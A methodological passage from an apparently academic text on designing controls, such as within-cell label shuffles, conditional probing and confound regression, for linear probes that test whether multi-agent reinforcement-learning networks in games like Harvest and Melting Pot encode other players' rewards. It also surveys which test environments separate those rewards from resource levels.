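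Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, give a formula for this percentage, which they call probe error reduction. It is one minus the ratio of the real task's error to the control task's error. With squared errors, that is 1 − 0.10/0.19 = 0.47. However, their own control shuffled the targets freely, which leaves nothing to predict. The control error is then about equal to the target's variance, so the formula gives little more than R². Their probes for the location of cities were fairly accurate about the continent but wrong by thousands of kilometres on average. Shuffling locations within each continent would have tested whether the networks encoded anything more precise than the continent.

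The within-cell shuffle comes from medical statistics. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from recordings of how people walk. The patients were mostly older than the healthy participants, so a classifier could succeed by detecting age. The researchers sorted people into six groups by age and sex and shuffled the diagnoses within each group. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was above 0.81 for the real diagnoses and still about 0.7 for the shuffled ones. After they matched patients and healthy participants by age and sex, the shuffled score fell to about 0.5. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*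 (2018) also combines several confounds into joint groups, much as a Harvest cell combines stock, time and positions.

*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objects that shuffled labels often stay correct in groups where most labels are the same. If 90% of a group are patients, a shuffled diagnosis matches the true one 82% of the time. For a reward probe, this seems more a limit of the data than a flaw in the test. On a stripped Harvest map, everybody's future reward is zero, so shuffling rewards within a cell changes nothing, and those moments can't show whether the network tracks anything beyond the cell. Researchers should report how much reward variance remains within cells, because the test can only use that variance.

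The table compares the two controls for four networks, again with ten levels of stock as the cells. "Noisy" means the noise has the same variance as W.

| What the network encodes | R², real rewards | R², random labels | Random-label selectivity | R², within-cell shuffle | Within-cell selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Stock exactly, W noisily | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
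| Stock and W, both exactly | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| W only, exactly | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Random labels barely distinguish the network that reads only the apple stock from the one that also receives a noisy signal of W. With the within-cell shuffle, the stock-only network scores zero.

The network that encodes only W shows how easily a researcher could misread the shuffled score. It has no separate representation of the stock, yet its probe still scores 0.66 on shuffled rewards, because W is itself a good guide to the cell. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, proved the general result. If X is a feature, Y the label, Y* the shuffled label and A the confound, then on average

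$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y^*) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, A)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

A feature that depends only on the label still covaries with the confound, and so with the shuffled label. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and squaring it gives the R² of 0.66. The 2018 work treated the shuffled score as the amount of confounding a classifier had learned. The 2019 proof shows that this holds only if the features are related to the label solely through the confound, as in the stock-only network. A shuffled score of 0.66 or 0.81 therefore doesn't measure how much a probe relied on apples. The gap between the real and shuffled scores is the informative number.

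Predicting each moment's reward from its cell's average and subtracting that score from the probe's can hide information that within-cell selectivity detects. Pimentel and colleagues' alternative to control tasks makes a similar comparison, between the information in the activations and the information in a simplified version of them, such as the word alone. In theory that difference is never negative, but only because the activations fully determine the simplified version. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because an agent that sees at most half the map can't determine the stock exactly. If a network encodes only a noisy signal of W, its probe scores 0.50 and the cell averages score 0.81, so the subtraction would suggest that the activations add nothing. On shuffled rewards the same probe scores 0.33, so its within-cell selectivity is 0.17.

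### Wide cells and sparse cells

If the cells are too wide, the stock still varies within them, and shuffling also removes part of the confound. The table shows the result for a network that encodes only the stock, so true selectivity is zero in every row. It assumes the stock is evenly spread over its range.

| Levels of stock | R², shuffled rewards | Apparent selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
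| 4 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.81 | Below 0.01 |

With four levels, a probe that reads only apples appears to have slightly more selectivity than the probe that scored 0.90. Chaibub Neto and colleagues had the same problem with age. They missed much of the confounding when they split age into two groups and detected more with four, but a fifth group changed nothing. They advise trying several divisions. In Harvest, that means dividing the cells further until the shuffled score stops rising.

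The choice of variables used to define the cells matters as much as the cells' width. Cells based on total stock would group maps with several living patches together with maps that have only one. A network that tracked living patches would then show positive selectivity even if it didn't represent anyone's reward. Basing the cells on expected regrowth would avoid this.

Cells can also be too small. If a cell contains only one moment, shuffling leaves its reward in place. With n independent moments, each keeps its own reward in one shuffle out of n, on average. The shuffled rewards then retain 1/n of the real variation within the cell, and R² squares that fraction. For the network that encodes both stock and W exactly, within-cell selectivity becomes

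$$0.19\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

This is 0 for one moment, 0.14 for two and 0.18 for five. Sparse cells therefore hide a real signal, but the loss shrinks quickly as moments are added.

The moments have to be independent, though, so researchers should count episodes per cell instead of steps. If each of 200 episodes stays in one cell during each of the ten periods, there are 2,000 visits, or five per cell when spread evenly over 400 cells. But if the researcher records which of four regions each of the four other players is in, there are 256 arrangements and 25,600 cells, and most cells get no visits. With that many variables, regression adjustment is more practical.

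*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) describes the same trade-off for this kind of shuffle in general. Wide bins produce false positives, while narrow ones leave too few samples to detect a real effect, and in some cases no width avoids both problems. A later paper with the same main title, *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026), finds that under a linear form of confounding, equally sized bins are best and enlarging them brings diminishing returns. Together with the formula above, this favours many small bins with a handful of episodes each over a few large ones.

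### A precedent: position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of control for a confound that resembles elapsed time: a hidden state's position in the reasoning. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into new runs of the same question where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state. States from early in the reasoning led to right answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from position alone.

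For the random-label control, they gave all states at the same position one random label. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real outcomes among states at the same position. The scores are AUROC, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Real outcomes | Random label per position | Selectivity | Shuffled within position | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
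| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The random-label scores of about 0.6 show that a linear probe can partly read position from a hidden state. The shuffled scores, close to 0.5, show that reading position helps little in predicting the real outcomes. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although the lowest was only 0.042.

A probe that reads only position can look selective here, for the same reason as in Harvest. If success declines steadily along the reasoning, such a probe can predict the decline far better than it can predict random labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas's claim that selectivity against random labels measures what the probe decodes beyond position is therefore too strong. The support for their conclusion that the probes read more than position comes from the within-position control.

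That control holds only position constant and mixes outcomes from different questions, so the probes could have detected which questions were easy. In a Harvest study with cells based on time alone, the probes could similarly detect the apple stock. Mehrafarin and Konstas also gave each control probe the regularisation penalty they had chosen for the real one. A control probe with its own penalty might score a little higher, so tuning the two separately would be safer.

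*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples, much like an episode-swap test. Its control probes stayed within 0.003 of the accuracy that position alone gives. Unlike these swaps, a within-cell shuffle doesn't keep the labels in order, so its scores vary too little to serve as a significance test.

### Probes for the rival explanations

Researchers can also train probes for confounds such as the apple stock, the step number and the agent's own future reward, using the same activations, episodes and type of probe as for others' rewards.

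A low score on a rival target is more informative than a high one. Suppose the network has an imperfect estimate of the stock, with errors unrelated to W. If the stock and W have a correlation of 0.9, the estimate can give a welfare probe at most 0.81 times the stock probe's R². If the stock probe scores 0.20, the stock accounts for at most 0.16, so a welfare score of 0.60 needs another explanation. If the stock probe scores 0.90, the stock could account for up to 0.73, so a welfare score of 0.70 would not be evidence of anything beyond the stock estimate.

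The assumption about errors may fail in practice, because an agent that sees only the apples near the other players could estimate the total stock badly and still predict their rewards well. The list of rival targets should therefore include local apple counts and expected regrowth as well as the total.

Ranking the probes by raw score would be misleading, because randomness limits how well any probe can predict return-to-go but not how well it can predict the present stock. If the limit is 0.70, a welfare probe that scores 0.65 has captured 93% of what is predictable, so a stock probe that scores 0.95 isn't clearly better.

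To test whether a probe is picking up the agent's own prospects, the researcher can measure how well the network's estimate of the agent's future reward alone predicts others' rewards. It should predict them much less well in the altruistic HarvestPatch groups than in groups that share rewards evenly, so the altruistic groups are better for separating the agent's prospects from others' welfare.

Comparing the two probes' directions is of limited help, because the result depends on whether one compares their weights or their patterns, meaning how strongly each unit varies with each probe's output. If a network encodes the stock in one unit and W in another, the probes' weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but their patterns have a similarity of 0.99 because the stock and W vary together. The weights separate the two quantities in this example, but they are less stable than the patterns.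 When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median similarity of 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

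## Can the analysis hold the resource state constant?

A researcher with recordings of Harvest or Cleanup can also adjust for the apples directly, without changing the probe's labels. The simulator can store the whole map at every step, so the researcher can calculate the resource state exactly. One adjustment compares the probe with a baseline probe trained on what the agent saw. Another measures how much the activations add to what known variables, such as the stock and the time, already predict. The researcher can also subtract those variables' effects from the data, or compare moments when the variables are equal but the other agents' rewards differ. Any of these methods can make a network that tracks only apples appear to track others' reward, or hide a real signal of that reward.

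The examples again use a correlation of 0.9 between the stock S and the others' reward W, and noise of variance 1 in a "noisy" signal of W.

### Probing the raw observation

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw observation to see how much a probe could work out without the network.

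They used macro F1, which averages separate scores for each possible answer so that the very common "never" doesn't dominate. The ranges cover the network's three layers.

| Input to the probe | Agent's direction: activations | Agent's direction: observation | Box's direction: activations | Box's direction: observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

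The one-square comparison favors the network because the activations at a square already combine information from the squares around it, while the baseline gets only that square's contents. With nine squares, the baseline's scores doubled and the network's barely rose. The gap was still large, which supports the claim that the network had computed something the board doesn't show directly.

Comparing against the baseline also kept Bush and colleagues from overstating their results. When they trained probes on the whole grid to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, the activations did only slightly better than the observation. They concluded that the network doesn't linearly represent its future actions step by step.

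In Harvest, a linear baseline would be too weak. A straight line through the apple count explains only 9% of the variation in the 13-cell patch's sustainable reward, so a network that calculated the regrowth rate could beat the baseline by 0.91 in R² without representing any other player. The baseline therefore needs either expected regrowth as an input or a model flexible enough to calculate it.

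### Adding what the agent saw earlier

A Sokoban player sees the whole board, but a Harvest agent sees only part of the map. A probe on the Harvest agent's activations can therefore outperform a probe on its current observation just because the activations retain information about apples it saw earlier.

Suppose each view estimates the stock with noise that has variance 1 and is independent across views, and the stock hardly changes over four views. The best prediction of W from the latest view alone has an R² of 0.81/2, or about 0.41. Averaging four views cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises R² to 0.81/1.25, or about 0.65. A network that did only this averaging would beat the present-observation baseline by 0.24.

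A fair baseline for a recurrent agent therefore has to include past observations. Using them all is impractical because a view of 11 by 11 cells has 121 cells, so a hundred views give at least 12,100 inputs, compared with 128 hidden units. A few hundred episodes can't constrain that many weights. Running averages of the apples in view, fading at several speeds, would be more manageable and would resemble what an LSTM's memory cells can hold. The baseline should also include the agent's own past positions, because they determine which apples it saw.

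But the baseline shouldn't include everything the agent saw. The hidden state is calculated from past observations and actions, so a flexible enough model with the full history can always match it. That history also includes observations of other players eating, the evidence a welfare-tracking agent would use. An agent's activations could therefore predict others' rewards less accurately than this baseline and still represent them. A baseline that uses only the history of resource variables gives a more useful comparison.

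### What the activations add to known variables

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information, as it did with the clock and the cell averages. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word can be more than one. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so the activations would score lower than the word alone, even though they contain the information the word lacks.

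Their method trains one probe on the baseline variables B and another on B together with the activations h:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(B, h) - \text{score}(B)$$

The activations then only need to add the information that B lacks. The comparison for elapsed time, which adds activations to a clock, uses the same method with the step number as B.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the conditional method to ELMo with the word as the baseline. Information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second when measured by plain subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured by the conditional method. Much of the apparent loss was therefore in information that the word already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger language model, part-of-speech information also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. The conditional method did not change the results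 for sentiment or the names of people and places.

For the network that encodes only a noisy signal of W, the stock and the activations together score 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the stock alone. The gain of 0.03 is 16% of the 0.19 that the stock leaves unexplained. A researcher should report both the gain and the percentage.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) advise against adding confounds to a decoder's inputs in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They argue that a combined score can't show which input the information came from. This is a good reason not to report the 0.84 by itself, but it isn't an objection to reporting the gain, which already subtracts the 0.81.

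Conditional probing has a different weakness. Hewitt and colleagues count information as new if the network has made it easier for the chosen kind of probe to read, which is sensible for a language model. But with the apple count as B and a linear probe, a Harvest network's calculation of regrowth would count as new information, so B has to include regrowth as well.

A ridge penalty can also create a false gain. If the penalty is the full sum of the squared weights and the activations contain an exact copy of S, the stock alone scores 0.61 and the stock with its copy scores 0.72, because splitting the weight between two copies halves the penalty. Leaving the weights on B unpenalised removes this false gain.

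### The price of correlated variables

When two predictors move together, the data contain few moments that could show which of them matters. If ρ is the correlation between the stock and the network's signal of reward, the variance of the estimated weight on that signal is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated predictors. This is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99, so the standard error grows by a factor of 2.3 or 7.1. At ρ = 0.99, 200 independent episodes determine the weight about as precisely as four would if the predictors were uncorrelated.

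With several adjustment variables, ρ² is the share of the signal's variance that they jointly explain. Stock, time, positions and expected regrowth may together bring ρ² to 0.98 even if none of them comes close alone. Each extra variable makes the adjustment more thorough but the estimate less precise.

Collinearity makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so it would be a mistake to drop the stock as a control to get a narrower interval. When the interval is wide, a gain near zero is no evidence that the network lacks a welfare signal.

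### Subtracting the resource

Confound regression removes the confounds' linear effect before probing. The researcher predicts each hidden unit's activation from the confounds and keeps only the prediction errors. The researcher can also do this to the target. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* (2020) did so, fitting the regression for the target on the training data and applying the same weights to the held-out data.

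The result depends on whether the researcher adjusts the activations, the welfare labels or both for the resource stock. Adjusting only the activations gives the same number as the conditional gain. The table shows the other options when the stock is the only confound.

| What the network encodes | Probe's R² minus the stock's | Gain over the stock | R², only reward adjusted | R², reward and activations adjusted |
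|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W noisily | −0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Stock exactly, W noisily | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| W exactly | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Stock and W, both exactly | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |

Adjusting only the reward for the stock underrates a network that encodes W perfectly but has no separate signal for the stock. The probe scores 0.19 because it would need the stock to subtract it. Adjusting both the reward and the probe's inputs gives 1, which is the gain in explained variance over the stock alone, divided by the 0.19 that the stock leaves unexplained.

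The regression has to be learned on training episodes alone. Snoek and colleagues showed why by predicting gender from brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset, accuracy on some analyses fell significantly below chance. This happened because regression on the whole dataset shrinks even accidental correlations between features and target. If a small positive correlation remains in the training set, the test set tends to have a negative one, so the classifier tends to predict the wrong class. In simulations with 1,000 noise features and a confound identical to the target, accuracy dropped to 0%. Learning the regression within each training set brought it back to 50%.

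In the 2019 journal version, they conclude that only this last procedure, of those they tested, appears to control for confounds properly. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2020) also found that the procedure gave better estimates of performance on new data, but reported mixed results when the confound's distribution differed between datasets. The distribution of resource states differs between Harvest populations, and regression weights fitted on a greedy group could have the wrong sign for a restrained one.

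Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found a failure that training-set regression doesn't prevent. As an extreme case, they used the target itself as the confound and removed it from the features of a dataset on bank customers. This should have made prediction harder, but a small decision tree improved from an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.98. Even after they shuffled the features, which destroyed any real information, removing the confound raised the score from 0.48 to 0.99. The subtraction had shifted the features by tiny amounts that depended on the confound, and the tree could split on these shifts.

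A hidden unit that is exactly zero at many steps would have the same problem, because subtracting the regression's prediction would turn those zeros into a rescaled copy of the stock. In Hamdan and colleagues' tests, linear models lost accuracy after confound regression, as they should, so the probe should be linear. But linear regression does not remove any curved relation between the stock and the activations.

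### Erasing a direction

A more drastic method fits a probe for the stock and deletes the probe's direction from the activations. If a network encodes only W, the best probe for the stock will be a probe for W, because W predicts the stock with an R² of 0.81. Deleting that direction removes W completely, so the welfare probe's score falls from 1 to 0, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had represented only apples.

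Suppose instead that the network encodes S and W in separate units. The first deletion removes the S unit and leaves W alone, but a new stock probe still scores 0.81 by reading W. A researcher who keeps deleting directions until the stock is unreadable therefore removes W in the second round. Kumar and colleagues' lemma describes a related hazard for classifiers, where even the first direction can mix in correlated features. A welfare score measured after deleting a stock direction is informative only if the score survives and the deletion worked.

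### Matching moments

Matching requires no regression model. The researcher looks for pairs of moments, from different episodes, with the same stock, step number and player positions but different rewards for the other players. The researcher then measures how often the probe predicts more reward for the moment that had more.

A probe that reads only the stock is right half the time, since it makes the same prediction for both moments in a pair. A probe on a network that represents the stock exactly and W noisily is right about 63% of the time. The comparison works even with the original probe, because the stock cancels within each pair. That probe had failed to transfer to independent data because it put a weight of 0.76 on the stock.

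Matching states closely on stock is not enough. The stock-only probe ranks 56% of pairs correctly when the stocks differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 77% when they differ by half a standard deviation. Exact matches on stock, time and every player's position are rare in a game with five or more players, so the researcher has to choose between loose matches and a small sample.

The selection can also bias the score. Snoek and colleagues dropped 46.1% of participants from one kind of scan and 39.6% from another to make gender and brain size nearly uncorrelated. Accuracy often rose, although they had expected it to fall. In a simulation, the classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong and only 20% of the retained ones. They had picked that simulation because it showed the effect clearly, so the usual bias is probably smaller. In the real scans, the retained participants were also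 easier to classify.

A reward probe would face a similar risk if the researcher kept only pairs with a large difference in reward, because those pairs are easier to rank. The researcher should set the matching rule before looking at predictions, and test the probe on the discarded moments too. Repeating the selection also helps when there are many possible matches. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* (2025) drew 100 balanced subsets of trials for this kind of control.

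### Controlling for the wrong apples

A statistical adjustment controls only for the variable that the researcher supplies. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the real temperature. Controlling for them left a significant but spurious correlation in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

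More data makes this worse, because leftover confounding is easier to detect in a larger sample. At a reliability of 0.80, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the false positive rate should have been 5% but was 16% in one setting with 3,000 people and 25% in another with 30,000 people and weaker correlations.

The simulator's apple counts are exact, but the researcher may use the wrong count. Suppose the network encodes only the number of apples in the agent's view, and the target is the reward that players in view will collect over the next few steps. The target has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of apples in view and depends on the rest of the map only through that number. The global apple count has a correlation of 0.8 with the number in view, so its correlation with the target is 0.72.

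The global count alone scores 0.52, and adding the activations raises the score to 0.81. The gain of 0.29 is 61% of what the global count left unexplained, and all of it comes from apples. Even if the two counts had a correlation of 0.95, the network would appear to explain 29% of what was left.

Here the global count behaves like a measurement of the local count with a reliability of 0.64. A researcher can fix this by controlling for the apples in the agent's view, those it saw earlier, those near each other player, and the total. Random errors in the network's own estimate of the stock cause no problem if the researcher controls for the true stock. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) warns that authors often claim to have controlled for something when they haven't. A study that used only the global count would make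 this mistake if it said "We controlled for apples."

### When the apples are part of the answer

Adding more controls eventually causes the opposite error. Players get their rewards by eating apples, so an agent that forecasts how well the others will do ought to take the apples into account. Adjusting for the apple stock then removes much of that forecast from the analysis.

Suppose W, the return-to-go, equals 0.9S plus a remainder with variance 0.19. Half of that remainder depends on things an observer could know, such as who can reach the apples, and the other half is luck. The best possible forecast has an R² of 0.905. After adjusting for the stock S, its gain in R² is 0.095, about a tenth of the raw figure. If the whole remainder were luck, the best forecast would be 0.9S and its gain would be zero. The researcher couldn't distinguish that forecast from a count of apples, because the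 two would be proportional at every step.

Matching on everything has the same effect. Two moments with identical maps, positions and hidden states for all the players differ in return-to-go only by chance, and no network could represent that difference beforehand. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (2022) warns that adjusting for many confounds may remove the signal of interest, and notes that the research question, not the data, determines what counts as a confound. A researcher asking whether the network contains anything about others' rewards beyond the resource should adjust for the stock, but that adjustment removes part of the answer if the question is whether the network forecasts others' prospects by any means.

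The error matters most for return-to-go. Current reward depends on whether a player is stepping onto an apple, so adjusting for the global stock removes little of its variation, but adjusting for the apples beside each player may remove nearly all of it. The researcher also has to avoid including the stock both before and after the step, because in Harvest the difference between the two, corrected for regrowth, is exactly the number of apples the group has just eaten.

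For cumulative reward, the causation is partly reversed, because what players have already eaten lowers the present stock. An agent could keep a tally by watching others eat, without using the stock at all. But in a group that strips the map, the stock determines the group's total so far, so adjusting for the stock leaves no variation in that total for even a perfect tally to explain. In a sustainable group the stock barely changes, so the adjustment removes little of the variation in the total. Smoothed reward has the same problem over a shorter period, mainly if the researcher adjusts for the recent history of the stock.

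A researcher can control for the resource state while removing less information by having the probe predict the difference between two other players' rewards. If both players draw on the same apples in similar amounts, the stock affects them equally and its effect cancels out. The probe then has to predict which player will get the apples. Positions still help predict that, and the researcher can adjust for them, but they are no longer confounded with how much food everyone has. This subtraction doesn't work for the group's total return-to-go. If ordinary play makes that total almost proportional to the stock, the researcher needs recordings in which the others earn different rewards from the same stock.

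## Which test environments separate others' rewards from the resource?

A game separates others' rewards from the resource if the resource state, the probed agent's own reward and the other players' reward all vary independently. If the others' reward varies independently of the apples but not of the agent's own reward, a probe could still predict it from the network's representation of the agent's own prospects. The agent must also be able to perceive what makes the others' rewards differ. If the simulator secretly halved the reward one player gets from an apple, no network could represent the change, and the probe's failure would not be evidence that the network ignores others' welfare.

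The perception requirement is hard to meet. In standard Harvest, an agent sees other players step on apples but never sees their rewards, and every apple gives a reward of 1 to whichever player eats it. Another player's eating an apple and getting a reward therefore always happen together, and nothing in the agent's experience could teach it to tell them apart. To learn the difference, the agent needs some experience of apples that give different rewards, even if only to itself.

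Daycare, a two-player game in Melting Pot, partly meets the requirement. A child can eat only one kind of fruit, and a parent can pick fruit for it from trees the child can't reach. Both players always see how long ago the child last ate, but all fruit looks the same to the parent. A researcher could reasonably test whether the parent's network tracks the child's hunger, though a probe for that might only be reading the hunger display from the input. Testing whether the network represents which fruit the child can eat would be fair only if the child's behaviour had already shown it.

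### Moving the coin

Researchers have already found this problem with agents' own goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

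They also examined the agent's estimate of its own future reward, which is closer to a probing study. Using 950 images from different stages of the levels, they compared the estimate with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, even though training had fitted the estimate directly to rewards from the coin. Nothing trains a self-interested Harvest agent to predict other players' rewards, so a researcher has even less reason to assume that a successful probe has found a representation of those rewards.

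Different parts of the agent relied on different cues. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, although its reward estimate was highest just before the wall. A probe result for one part of a network may therefore not hold for the part that chooses actions.

A test that moves the cue needs a new baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference. For a reward probe, the equivalent baseline is the score that a stock-only network would get on the same altered data.

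In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn from because they came up more often than the reward. Harvest has a similar imbalance, since apples are in view on most steps while another player's reward arrives only occasionally.

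*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training may not settle whether an agent learns the true goal or a proxy goal, which mostly calls for the same behaviour. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and *distinguishing* if some such policy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training gets within 0.01 of the best average return. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If every later level is distinguishing by more than 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.5.

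The paper proposes letting an adversary choose training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. It proves that this works when the optimisation is good enough. In its experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but still failed in some cases.

A probing study could use the adversary to search for Harvest test maps on which a prediction based only on the resource stock is furthest from the other agents' expected reward. The search should average their reward over many simulated continuations of each map, or it will mostly pick maps where some agent got lucky.

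### Two rooms and a button

Hughes and colleagues built three small games that partly separate others' rewards from the resource. Two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In Give apples, the left player starts with twice as many apples as the right player and can add more apples to the right-hand room without losing any. In Dictate apples, all the apples start on the left, and the left player can send everything it hasn't eaten to the other room. In Take apples, the right player starts with half as many apples as the left player and can remove all the remaining apples from the left-hand room.

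The table shows what a press does to the apples each player can still collect.

| Game | Own apples | Other player's apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | No change | Up | Up |
| Dictate | Down to zero | Up by the same amount | No change |
| Take | No change | Down to zero | Down |

Give and Take separate the other player's prospects from the presser's own. Dictate separates them from the total number of apples, but there they have a correlation of −1 with the presser's own prospects. A probe refitted on Dictate alone could therefore succeed by flipping the sign of the agent's own expected reward. Pooling data from Dictate and Give would reveal this, because the sign flip fails in Give.

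None of the three games separates the other player's reward from the apples in that player's room. Each episode ends when the players have collected all the apples, so the number of apples in the other player's room equals that player's return-to-go unless somebody presses the button later. A network that counts the apples in each room would therefore appear to track the other player's welfare perfectly.

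The researcher also can't rely on agents to press the buttons. Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents didn't press them because pressing earns them nothing. Agents that lost reward for being ahead pressed significantly more often in Give and Dictate, and agents that lost reward for being behind pressed in Take. But when these agents pressed would depend on who was ahead, which is one of the things the researcher wants to vary freely. A script that presses at random times avoids this dependence. If the other room is out of view, though, the agent can learn of the change only from the press itself, so the probe may detect a memory of the press.

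### Mushrooms that pay other people

In Melting Pot's Externality Mushrooms, a mushroom's color determines who is rewarded when somebody eats it. A red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, split equally among all the players, and a blue one gives 3, split among everybody except the eater. The effect of orange mushrooms differs between versions. In Agapiou and colleagues' rules, eating one reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25. In Guo and colleagues' SocialJax rules, it reduces every agent's reward by 0.2. The table assumes five players, as in the Melting Pot scenarios.

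| Mushroom | Eater's reward | Each other player's reward | Steps to digest, Melting Pot | Steps to digest, SocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 15 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 10 | 20 |
| Orange, Melting Pot | −0.1 | 0 | Not stated | – |
| Orange, SocialJax | −0.2 | −0.2 | – | Not stated |

The number of mushrooms eaten doesn't determine the group's reward, because each mushroom gives the group a total of 1, 2 or 3 depending on its colour. The reward is also immediate, so a probe for current reward can be tested without waiting for regrowth to affect rewards.

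How well the game separates a player's own reward from another's depends on who eats. If the probed agent eats red, green and blue mushrooms equally often, its reward and another player's have a correlation of −0.997 over those meals, so a researcher who recorded only those meals would replace one confound with a stronger one. If all five players eat the three colours equally often, the correlation between any two players' rewards over all meals is only 0.05, because two players who are both watching a third eat get the same reward.

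A probe can recover every player's rewards from a network that tracks which colours of mushroom players eat, even if the network doesn't represent them as rewards. Digestion time is another cue, since players can't move while they digest and blue mushrooms take longest. Others' rewards also remain tied to the resource, because the colours that give other players the most reward do the most to restock the map. Eating any mushroom can make red ones regrow, but only eating green or blue can bring back green, and only eating blue can bring back blue.

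The orange mushrooms in Melting Pot and SocialJax would test different things. In Melting Pot, the mushroom hurts other players only by destroying food, so their future rewards still depend on the resource. In SocialJax, it lowers their rewards directly, but it lowers the eater's by the same amount. Neither mushroom harms other players without also changing the food supply or the eater's own reward.

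Self-interested groups may also provide little useful data. Guo and colleagues report that agents ate about 4 blue mushrooms under individual rewards and about 20 under a common reward. Scripted players could instead eat each colour at a set rate.

### Coins

Coins comes closest to what a welfare test needs. Two players share a room in which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. When the probed agent takes a coin, its own reward is always 1 and the number of coins always falls by one, while the other player's reward is either 0 or −2.

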